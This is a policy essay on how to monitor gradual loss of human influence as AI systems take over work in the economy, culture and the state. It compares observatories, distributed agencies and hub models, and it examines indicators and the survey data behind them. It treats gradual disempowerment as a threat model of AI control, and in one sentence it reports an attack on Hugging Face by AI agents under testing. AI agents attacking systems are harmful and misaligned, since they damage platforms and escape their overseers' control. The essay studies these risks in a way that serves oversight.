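# One observatory or many agencies: how to organise the monitoring of human influence over AI-run systems

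## What would be monitored, and the ways to organise it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work and make some of the decisions that used to require people. Some AI risk researchers worry that, as this continues, people will slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any single takeover event. They want someone to measure how much influence people still have. It is an open question whether this should be done by a new body with that one job, by existing statistical offices, regulators and international organisations, or by a central office that works with them.

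In the United Kingdom, for example, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. But the ONS describes adoption as "relatively shallow", and only a tenth of the firms that use AI say they use it extensively. Job cuts were most common among medium-sized firms, but just under 7% of those reported any. On media use, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a summary of the communications regulator's yearly research, reports that 54% of UK adults use AI tools and that about one in eight of those users turn to them for conversation. In media production, the BBC has piloted AI-assisted news summaries, according to the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom*.

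Fewer figures are available for the courts. Sackman (2025), in *Courts*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that the office supporting the judiciary had bought 300 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant for senior judges. The Justice AI Unit, a government team, describes pilots in which software transcribes hearings in place of a judge's handwritten notes. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, commits judges to AI that supports judicial decisions rather than replacing them.

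A labour statistician, a media regulator and a court administrator each see AI doing somewhat more than before, and none has much cause for alarm. The ONS describes businesses, Ofcom reports under a duty to research media literacy, and the judiciary looks after its own rules. None of them has the job of asking whether the three increases are connected.

Useful technologies tend to spread in many places at once, so the spread of AI across many institutions may not mean that people are losing influence over them. A judge who reads a machine's transcript, for example, still decides the case. To find out, somebody would have to monitor these institutions, and would first need to know what to look for.

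### Human influence, and how it could shrink

Human influence is the degree to which what people want and do shapes what an economy, a culture or a state does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people exert it. They exert it deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also exert it without anyone intending it, because institutions cannot run without people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

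The second route is easy to overlook because every society has had it. A state needs taxes from its citizens' earnings, officials to carry out its orders, and soldiers, who could refuse them. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police. An economy pays people for their work, and they spend that money on things they want. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour have stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Ideas and customs have also needed people to carry them, which limited how much harm a bad one could do before it ran out of carriers.

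AI may remove institutions' need for people. If machines do most of the work, staff the offices and write most of what people read, institutions could carry on, and even grow, whether or not they serve anyone. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that human influence could erode in this way as AI replaces people. The closest precedent that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because it depends less on its citizens' taxes, it is under less pressure to listen to them. The precedent supports only one link in the argument. Norway has drawn large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so the source of a government's money does not determine how it treats people.

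*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control over its future as a collective capacity to set goals and reset them. It describes how this control can be lost gradually, without anyone planning it, as local delegations accumulate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. On this account, the problem is the combined effect of the delegations, which no individual firm or ministry has a reason to calculate.

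The hypothesis is hard to monitor partly because ordinary signs of health may stay good throughout. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but steer a shrinking share of decisions. National income would not show the relative kind. The law would not show it either, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The paper's shorthand for influence is a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (a strong effective say). Placing a society on that scale requires judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, so a country that a handful of people steer through AI systems might score quite well.

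The other difficulty is that changes in one field cause changes in others. Suppose AI takes over much paid work, and the government replaces the lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI companies. Labour statistics would show wages falling as a share of income, household surveys would show living standards holding up, and tax records would show healthy receipts. Only somebody who looked at all three would notice that the state now supports its citizens more than they support it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this removes an old reason for governments to answer to their citizens. A change that shows only when data from several fields are combined is a cross-domain signal.

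All of this remains a hypothesis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put a version of it to a machine-learning conference in *Position*, a position paper, which is a format for arguing a view. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue unhindered, when in practice society shapes how a technology develops. This seems a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, since unions, courts and voters may all push back. It has less force against measuring human influence, because the critic would also want a record of where people kept their influence as evidence. It does bear on how much money a government should spend on monitoring.

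### Structural risk

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, meaning one that comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because debate at the time sorted AI risks into only accidents and misuse. Their main illustration is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one reading of the history, this helped to start the war and to widen it, though historians still argue over how much it mattered.

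The same essay offers a rough test. A danger has a structural cause if it would remain about as great after one person changed their behaviour, such as an engineer becoming more careful or a user less malicious. The boundary depends on how far back one traces the causes, though. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars. The death looks like an accident if one considers only the last step, but the step before it looks like the result of competitive pressure.

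Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that structural harms build up over long enough periods that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be so subtle that nobody detects them until people have already ceded authority. Both can be true, but the extra time helps only if somebody is monitoring for these changes.

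### Monitoring is not regulating

A monitor observes and reports, while a regulator sets or enforces rules and can punish those who break them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international capability for detecting AI systems that slip out of control, states explicitly that the capability would not be a regulatory body. The same distinction applies to monitoring human influence, although human influence is a property of whole societies and the paper deals with the behaviour of AI systems.

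One organisation can both regulate and run surveys. Ofcom does both for broadcasting, while the ONS runs surveys but has no power to fine a firm for replacing its staff. Combining the jobs has a drawback, because people speak more freely to someone who cannot use the answer against them. That is part of the reasoning behind statistical confidentiality, the legal rule that data given for statistics may be used only for statistics and may not identify the respondent. But a regulator can often demand records that a statistician has to ask for. A monitor of human influence could work without the power to impose sanctions, but it would need data and the freedom to publish what it finds.

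### Three arrangements

A dedicated observatory is a single body whose main task is to track human influence and report on it. In the British example, it would combine the business survey, the media survey and whatever the courts could supply with data of its own, and publish a view on whether they form a pattern. One body would then be responsible for the question, which no body is now. But if the observatory made a mistake or closed, no other body would be doing the same work.

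Under distributed monitoring, each existing agency tracks the part that falls in its own field. Much of this already happens, though it isn't called distributed monitoring. For example, the ONS recently added questions about how extensively firms use AI and how many of their staff use it. By default, however, no one looks at all the agencies' results together.

In a hub-and-network model, a central body sets the definitions and makes the overall assessment, while national or sectoral bodies supply the data. The European Environment Agency works roughly like this. The hub can stay small because its members collect the data, but its assessment can only be as good as the data they send.

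"Many agencies" can mean overlap, where two or more agencies watch the same thing and one can catch what another misses, or division, where each watches a different part and nobody checks anybody else's. Arguments for distributed monitoring often mix the two. The ONS and Ofcom divide the field, so Ofcom's media survey won't reveal an error in the ONS's business survey. The ONS does overlap with the government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, which also asks firms about AI and found that 41% of those handling digitised data use it.

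Overlap between agencies gives less protection when they share a weakness. Both of those surveys ask the business, so they miss employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone. There may be many such employees, since 55% of employees in a separate ONS survey said they used AI for work or education. When a single cause makes all monitors fail together, this is called a common-mode failure, and how much extra monitors raise the chance of detection depends heavily on how many of these they share. Overlap within one field also doesn't help to detect cross-domain signals. For example, ten agencies that all survey businesses would collect no information about the courts.

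### Criteria for choosing

Nine considerations bear on the choice.

| Criterion | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Coverage of gaps between mandates | A change that falls between two agencies' duties goes unrecorded, however well each does its own job. |
| Detection of cross-domain signals | Some losses of influence show only when somebody puts data from several fields together. |
| Expertise | A figure about court software means little to someone who does not know how a court works. |
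| Access to data | Much of the evidence sits in tax files, court systems and company logs that outsiders cannot open. |
| Comparability over time | A slow change shows only in a series that asks the same question in the same way for years. |
| Resistance to silencing | A government or company that dislikes a finding may try to bury it, or to close the office that made it. |
| Accountability | Somebody has to answer for a warning that came too late, or for a false one. |
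| Cost | The money has other uses, and the hypothesis may turn out to be wrong. |
| Speed of set-up | Whatever changes before the first measurement is lost as a baseline. |

Gaps between mandates already exist in work on AI safety. Google DeepMind's report excludes structural risks on the grounds that they are unlikely to have a single technical solution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, says structural risks "are not a design target" of its list. Each choice is sensible, since an auditor inside one company could hardly see what is happening to an entire labour market, but together they leave structural risks for someone else to cover.

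Access to data looks hardest where the stakes for the individual are high. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of AI language models and connects it to the societal hypothesis, but the companies that run the models hold most of the conversations such work needs. Data on courts is not much easier to get. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, reports that the exact number of American judges who use AI is unknown, because not all of them disclose it and many courts and judges decide for themselves. The best recent survey, described in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), drew a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 5.4% used one daily. Because more than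 three-quarters of the sample did not reply, a higher figure next year could mean that more judges use AI, or only that different judges replied.

Even well-run surveys can be hard to compare from year to year. Ofcom changed its methods for the 2026 research and warns that this year's trends are only indicative. It was entitled to improve its survey, but a body whose main concern was the long series might have run the old method alongside the new one for a year. Running both costs money, and an agency with other duties finds that expense easy to cut.

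## What researchers on structural AI risk have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could happen, and their first suggestion for addressing it is to measure it. They list metrics for the economy, culture and politics, and for the effects these have on one another. They expect the work to be hard, partly because there are no external reference points. Nobody knows the true level of human influence in any society, so the metrics can't be checked against it the way a thermometer can be checked against boiling water.

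### The proposed indicators

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues start from the labour share, the part of national income that pays people for their work. They want to add an AI share of gross domestic product (GDP), separate from labour and capital. National accounts divide income mainly between those two, so whatever a firm earns by using AI is counted as someone's profits.

Separating out the AI share would take difficult choices. Suppose a law firm takes in £1 million a year and has no costs except £600,000 in wages. It then replaces £200,000 of wages with a £50,000 AI subscription. Wages fall from 60% to about 42% of the value the firm adds, which is now £950,000 because the subscription counts as a purchase from another firm. Statisticians could define the AI share as the £50,000 the firm pays or as the £200,000 of work the software replaced, which is four times as much. Somebody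 would have to pick a definition and get other countries to use it too.

The other economic metrics are the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. Decisions made mainly by AI are hard to count, because a board that approves whatever its software recommends still formally makes every decision. Spending leaves payment records, so it is easier to track, but a monitor would have to decide whether a manager who sets a monthly limit and never reviews the spending is supervising it.

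The cultural metrics include the share of widely consumed content created mostly by AI, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and how ideas pass between people as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues want tests of how well the leading models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies, since most existing tests cover science and mathematics. They also want closer monitoring of deployed systems and their influence on users.

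No single kind of organisation could easily do all of this. Researchers can survey people about AI companions, but the platforms hold the best records of what people watched, and the developers hold the conversations. The metrics are also evidence of different things. A persuasion test measures how much a model could change people's opinions, while the share of AI-made content measures how much of it has reached them, whether or not it changed their opinions.

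For politics, the list has the complexity of legislation (as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law); the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. The complexity of legislation would be easy to track, because laws are public and a program could measure their length and count their cross-references. But legislatures wrote long and tangled laws well before AI, so it would be hard to tell what caused an increase.

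Measuring AI's role in policymaking would be more informative, but even institutions that take an interest keep patchy records. According to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, the European Parliament has required its staff to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but elected members don't have to disclose it for speeches or amendments. Staff have come across AI-written amendments that refer to laws that don't exist.

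Counts of political activity could mislead. The Czech news report *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi*, from Update EU, relays claims by unnamed parliamentary sources that some members use AI to inflate their activity, that written questions to the European Commission are rising, and that the Commission uses AI to answer them. If the sources are right, AI is doing part of the work on both sides of a procedure meant to hold officials to account, and a monitor that only counted questions would record this as growing scrutiny.

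### Effects that pass from one field to another

Kulveit and colleagues' last group of metrics concerns what they call interaction effects. They suggest early-warning indicators for feedback loops, historical studies of earlier technologies, and analysis of how far AI takes part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation.

Researchers on structural AI risk doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check. The links between the three can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. Trying to fix a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a state regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what its citizens see and hear. If reformers respond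 by giving voters more control over the state, the state becomes more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

Kulveit and colleagues don't say which institution should do the measuring, but their argument implies that at least one body has to interpret the indicators together. If a government started licensing AI-made news and the media regulator then found less of it, the regulator could reasonably report an improvement. An electoral commission would have nothing to report, because the voting rules hadn't changed. Both would be right about their own field, but neither would have recorded that the government now decides which news people may receive. The body that interprets the indicators doesn't have to collect them all, and would probably struggle to, since Kulveit and colleagues think the subject needs economists, political scientists, sociologists, anthropologists and others.

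The argument also counts against leaving the whole assessment to one government office. The state is among the systems that might stop responding to people, and an office funded and staffed by the state would be reporting on its own employer. A charity or a university would be more independent of ministers but would still need funding, possibly from AI companies. This seems a good reason to publish the underlying data, so that others can check the central assessment.

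A purely national monitor could also miss shifts in power between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may become those where people have the least influence. Each cautious country could then report steady human influence at home while losing power internationally.

### New bodies or new capacity in government

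Earlier writers on structural risk said less about institutions. In their 2019 essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed how to classify the causes of harm and didn't favour one kind of monitor over another. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark went further in 2021 and asked governments to invest in their own capacity to measure and monitor the capabilities and effects of AI systems. This new capacity could sit in one government office or in several.

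Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis holds that many smaller AI harms could weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises the harms in her scenario as including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Existing agencies already handle several of these. Data-protection authorities deal with surveillance, for instance, and labour statisticians would detect much of the economic disruption. But her hypothesis implies that somebody should also assess the harms together, because the danger lies in their combination.

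Sahoo (2026) makes the strongest case for new bodies in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper about a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Sahoo argues that institutions neglect slow problems because visible crises attract all the attention. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts away from long-term work, until the institution can no longer do that work. He proposes institutions devoted to prevention, with constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change.

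In Sahoo's simulations, milder remedies such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from his model's equations, not from observing any government, so they are weak evidence about timing. The concern about staffing is more convincing and applies directly to monitoring, because an analyst who maintains a slow-moving data series is an obvious person to reassign in an emergency. A separate body with its own budget would offer some protection, and so might a ring-fenced unit in a statistical office.

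Official advisers have also recently called for new capacity. On 16 November 2026 two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and the other on ethics, published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They observe that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI. They want Europe to get better at testing and governing AI systems without relying on the developers or on others outside Europe. They also call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses, while safeguarding democratic accountability and human agency.

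DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an institute concerned with human dignity and technology, notes that the Commission itself called the two groups' joint statement an unusual step. The commentary's headline also includes the question of whose agency the advisers mean, which a monitor would have to answer before it could measure anything. The advisers describe a capacity mainly for testing AI systems. A laboratory that can tell whether a model is safe to release may not know whether judges or voters have less say than they did five years ago, so a monitor of human influence would need other staff and other data.

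### Observatories that exist or are planned

*Algorithmen unter Beobachtung* ("Algorithms under Observation"), from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, makes a general case for AI observatories. It describes them as independent institutions that bring together researchers, civil society, policymakers and affected communities. They would map where AI systems are in use, assess the effects on different groups, and explain the findings to the public. HIIG accepts that observatories lack legal authority, but expects them to be more independent than regulators, which it describes as often underfunded, politically constrained and late to act.

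One of HIIG's examples is SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to detect welfare fraud. SyRI disproportionately singled out poorer and migrant neighbourhoods, and a court eventually ruled that it violated human rights. HIIG argues that an observatory could have identified the pattern earlier. That may be true, but the observatory would have needed access to the records, and HIIG itself complains that the companies behind AI systems monopolise the data and expertise needed to understand them. Gradual disempowerment would also be harder to spot than SyRI, because there might be no particular system to examine and no group that is clearly worse off than its neighbours.

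HIIG lists several existing AI observatories and similar organisations, but most of them measure something other than human influence over AI-run systems. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory follows government policies and strategies in 69 countries. The European Commission's AI Watch follows markets, technical capacity and the implementation of policy. Canada's OBVIA, a university-led collaboration, comes closer because it studies the effects of AI on society. Brazil set up an observatory in 2024 that emphasises diverse forms of knowledge and cooperation among countries of the global South. These examples show that governments and universities are willing to fund AI observatories, but they are much weaker evidence that an observatory can detect a slow loss of human influence.

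*Tracking AI Influence* is a volunteer-run dashboard website about gradual disempowerment. It gathers metrics of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society alongside recent news. A site like this costs very little and needs nobody's permission, so it can start years before a public body could. But the volunteers have no power to obtain unpublished data, and nothing obliges them to keep the site going. If a government survey changes its questions, they can only note the break in the data.

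Alesvia has announced a more ambitious project called Alesvia Watch, which was still at the planning stage in April 2026. The organisation claims that no institution systematically tracks how deployed AI systems affect human autonomy. It plans to publish quarterly reports, quick studies of new products, open datasets and a public tracker of incidents such as chatbot dependency and manipulation. The tracker would suit harms to individuals better than gradual disempowerment, which might produce no incidents at all. For example, nobody files an incident report when a company stops hiring junior staff because software does their work.

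The European Parliament's plan has more official backing. On 12 November 2026 its members voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution proposing a "European Parliament AI observatory". The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* describes it as an administrative unit that would support parliamentary committees. It would evaluate AI-related laws once they are in force and analyse how AI affects democratic processes and the balance between EU institutions. A European Parliament letter had already put the idea on the agenda for a meeting with national parliaments that April.

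Still, the resolution proposing the unit is non-binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* points out, and the unit would have to use existing structures at no extra cost. That makes it quick to set up but also easy to neglect. It would cover much of the political part of Kulveit and colleagues' list but little of the rest. It would also help to oversee the Parliament's own use of AI, which would give it good access to records but make its relationship with the members it reports on awkward.

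The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told its members that their mandate ranges from the most advanced systems to the effects already being felt across societies and economies. He also said that no country, company or field of research can see the full picture alone, which is close to the argument for a central assessment. A panel like this could bring together the evidence on human influence, but it would depend on others to produce the data.

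It would also have to find time for the subject. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the 2026 attack on the online platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control and pointed towards an independent supervisory body. These were reasonable responses to a serious event, and one brief doesn't establish the panel's priorities. But it is an example of the competition for attention that worries Sahoo, which a monitor with a broad mandate would face every year.

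### Can the hypothesis guide measurement?

A deeper objection to all these plans is that nobody has explained precisely how gradual disempowerment would happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are too vague about social mechanisms, by which he means the recurring causal processes through which people, institutions and shared meanings shape how a technology spreads and what follows. He complains that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback in the other direction, such as organised opposition, so they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with little resistance.

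Jedlička directs this at the scenarios as forecasts, but it is also a problem for monitoring, because without an agreed mechanism it is unclear which indicators should count as warnings. When government payments replace lost wages, as in the earlier case, this is a warning sign on Kulveit and colleagues' account, but it could be good news on an account that gives more weight to political conflict, because voters demanded compensation and got it. A fall in the number of strikes is just as ambiguous, since it might mean that workers are content or that they have no leverage left.

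Jedlička also emphasises that people respond to what they believe is happening. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A published measure of human influence could have similar effects. A bad score might provoke people into defending their influence, which would reverse the trend, or it might convince them that resistance is pointless. In either case the monitor would have changed what it was measuring, and an accurate warning that people acted on would later look like a false alarm.

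Kulveit and colleagues concede some of this. Their research questions include how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, where the tipping points lie, and how to tell whether an intervention works. A monitor that set alarm levels today would have to guess where the tipping points lie. If Sahoo is right about the mechanism, it should track whether governments keep moving analysts from long-term work to emergencies. A monitor could at least count those moves, but Sahoo's mechanism is one of several proposed, and nobody has yet tested it against real institutions.

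The best available reply is that measurement can help settle which mechanism is right, provided the monitor chooses indicators on which the rival accounts disagree. In the example of wages and government payments, it could also record whether the payments change when voters elect a different government. If they do, voters still influence them, but if they stop changing, Kulveit and colleagues' reading becomes more plausible. The monitor should also count what Jedlička says the scenarios leave out, such as successful campaigns against automation, laws that reserve decisions for people, and organisations that bring people back after trying AI. If monitoring began only after researchers agreed on the mechanism, they would lack the early years of data they need to reach that agreement.

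Separate series on wages, media and law-making can be useful even to people who disagree about how changes in one area lead to changes in another. A single index of human influence is harder to defend, because whoever compiles it must decide how much a fall in the labour share matters compared with, say, a rise in AI-drafted amendments, and that depends on how one leads to the other.

Even perfect data would not settle disagreements about values. Kulveit and colleagues warn that owning capital may not protect people, citing the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Someone else could find the same history reassuring, since many aristocrats stayed comfortable and most other people eventually gained. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on whether AI systems would leave people as secure as industrial society left the aristocrats.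 A monitor could report that human influence had fallen without settling that argument, as long as it measured influence separately from how well people live.

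## Business use of AI: a measurement already spread across many bodies

Organisations already collect some of the data Kulveit and colleagues want, but none collects it to track human influence.

| Holder | What it collects or can examine | What falls outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| National statistical offices, such as the US Census Bureau and the ONS | Employment, wages and firms' use of AI | Who makes the decisions inside those firms |
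| Sector regulators, such as Ofcom or a financial supervisor | AI use and automated decisions in the industry they oversee | Every other industry |
| Government auditors and public registers of algorithms | AI tools that public bodies declare or auditors inspect | Tools that officials use without declaring them |
| International bodies, such as the OECD and the EU's statistical office, Eurostat | Comparisons between countries | Anything that national bodies don't collect |
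| AI companies | Records of conversations with their models and of what their AI agents do | Use of competitors' products |
| Apparently nobody, as a regular series | AI share of GDP; share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; unsupervised spending by AI systems; AI's part in lobbying; how far votes still change outcomes | |

Most of the indicators in the last row concern who makes decisions, and firms' ordinary records seldom show this. Regulators and auditors come closest to examining such questions, but they tend to look at one firm or programme at a time, which rarely produces a data series that runs for years.

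Firms' use of AI is at the other extreme, because several bodies measure it. This case therefore shows how distributed monitoring works in favourable conditions.

### One American survey and its two questions

The Census Bureau measures business use of AI mainly through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, describes the survey's design. The Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses and contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, so it reaches each firm every 12 weeks. After a year it draws a new sample. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms replied in each round, roughly one in ten of those contacted.

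From September 2023 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It worded the question cautiously to capture significant uses of AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports a first result of 3.7% of firms. By late 2025 the figure had reached about 10%.

A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its adverts and other software to sort its invoices could truthfully have answered no. Such cases are probably common. Only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

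In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. The measured rate rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%, or to 18% in Allen's calculation, which averages four rounds to smooth out noise. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. By July the rate was 22%, up four points in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Firms had predicted this quite well. Their plans around the turn of the year implied 22% within six months, according to a special supplement to the survey that Bonney and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

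Combining the growth within each series gives an estimated increase in AI use by a factor of about 3.3. The old measure grew by a factor of about 2.7 over two years, and the new one has since grown by a factor of about 1.2. Plotting all these figures as one line would overstate the growth, showing an almost sixfold rise from 3.7% to 22%, because about 8 of the 18 percentage points came from the change of question.

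Even that estimate assumes that before November 2025 AI spread through marketing, accounts and other functions at the same pace as through production. If firms adopted it for marketing first, the true rise was smaller. The Bureau's fortnightly question can't show whether they did, because it didn't cover those functions at the time.

The same correction doesn't work for every industry either. Allen reports that the new question increased measured use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. His figures imply that manufacturing went from just under 5% to about 12%. Multiplying the old manufacturing figure by the national ratio of 1.8 would give only about 8.5%, which is much too low. The same method would give about 41% for professional services, but the survey found 33%.

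Users therefore have to treat the two series as separate, compare growth only within each, and make any adjustment industry by industry. Poleg, who runs a private data dashboard, shows the change as a break and warns readers not to mistake the jump for growth. The Bureau could have made this easier by keeping the old wording for a random half of the sample for a few months after the change. Comparing the halves would have separated the effect of the wording from real growth in each industry.

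This problem may soon return. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that the Bureau invited comments in September 2026 on further changes to its questions about AI's economic effects. The Bureau should still be willing to change its questions. The 2023 wording missed much of what firms were doing, and keeping it for the sake of consistency would have been worse than changing it.

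### Why the surveys disagree

Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff use it themselves. A statistician could correctly report that 10% of firms use AI, that 91% of people work for a firm that uses AI, or that 30% of workers use AI.

The real surveys differ in the same way, and also in what they count as use:

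| Measure | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | December 2025 | US firms using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with large firms counting for more | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | November 2025 | Share of the US workforce at firms using any of seven technologies | 78% |
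| Atlanta Fed survey, language models only | November 2025 | Share of the US workforce at firms using AI that generates text | 54% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| ONS business survey | June 2026 | UK firms with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology | 35% |

Allen thinks the largest part of the gap between the American figures comes from the difference between counting firms and counting workers. Firms with 250 or more staff are under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they use AI the most. This difference explains some of the gap, but probably less than Allen suggests. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census Bureau's own survey by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Even among firms with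 at least 250 employees, the Census Bureau found just 37% used AI.

Much of the remaining gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, so an executive at a factory with robot arms could answer yes even if the factory didn't use a chatbot. A list also reminds people of things they would otherwise forget. Allen says that senior leaders may also now feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, by contrast, about one respondent in ten didn't know whether the firm used AI.

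A different weakness of the worker survey is that it counts light and heavy users together. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The difference matters for monitoring human influence, since someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a month has handed over almost no decisions.

Converting one country's figures into another's is harder still. Eurostat coordinates a survey across 32 countries that asks firms about their use of eight named technologies for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed found that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. It applied the European pattern to the American production figure of about 7% in early 2025 and predicted that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau asked firms the broader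 question that November, it found that 17% did. Applying the same pattern to the October production figure of 10% gives a prediction of about 45%, which is even further from the survey result.

The St. Louis Fed suspects that Eurostat's list of technologies leads more firms to report using AI. It found that the European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees made little difference. A conversion that works well across European countries was wrong by a factor of two or more in the United States.

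Having several surveys did help researchers find the flaw in the American question. For about two years, they had noticed that 35% to 40% of workers said they used AI, while only 5% to 7% of firms did. Some early papers took the low figure to mean that AI was spreading slowly through firms. The mismatch led others to examine the wording, and the St. Louis Fed now attributes it mostly to how AI use was measured.

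This is a benefit of overlap, but it came about informally. No organisation was responsible for explaining why the surveys disagreed, so nobody did until some economists took an interest.

### What only the companies can measure

AI companies can use records that surveys don't capture. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see what happens inside such companies.

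Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The term comes from the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

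The index comes closer to measuring human influence than the Census Bureau's question, because it distinguishes a tool that helps from a system that does most of the job. But it doesn't measure who chooses the goals. A researcher who decides what to study and hands the experiments to an AI system may have lost very little influence or even gained some.

An outsider can read the scale and dispute where its levels should lie, but can't recalculate the 26%. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. Nobody outside the company can draw a second sample, have people rate it, or check whether staff just began to describe their work differently. The change from under 1% to 26% is large enough that its direction is probably right, but its exact size is much less certain.

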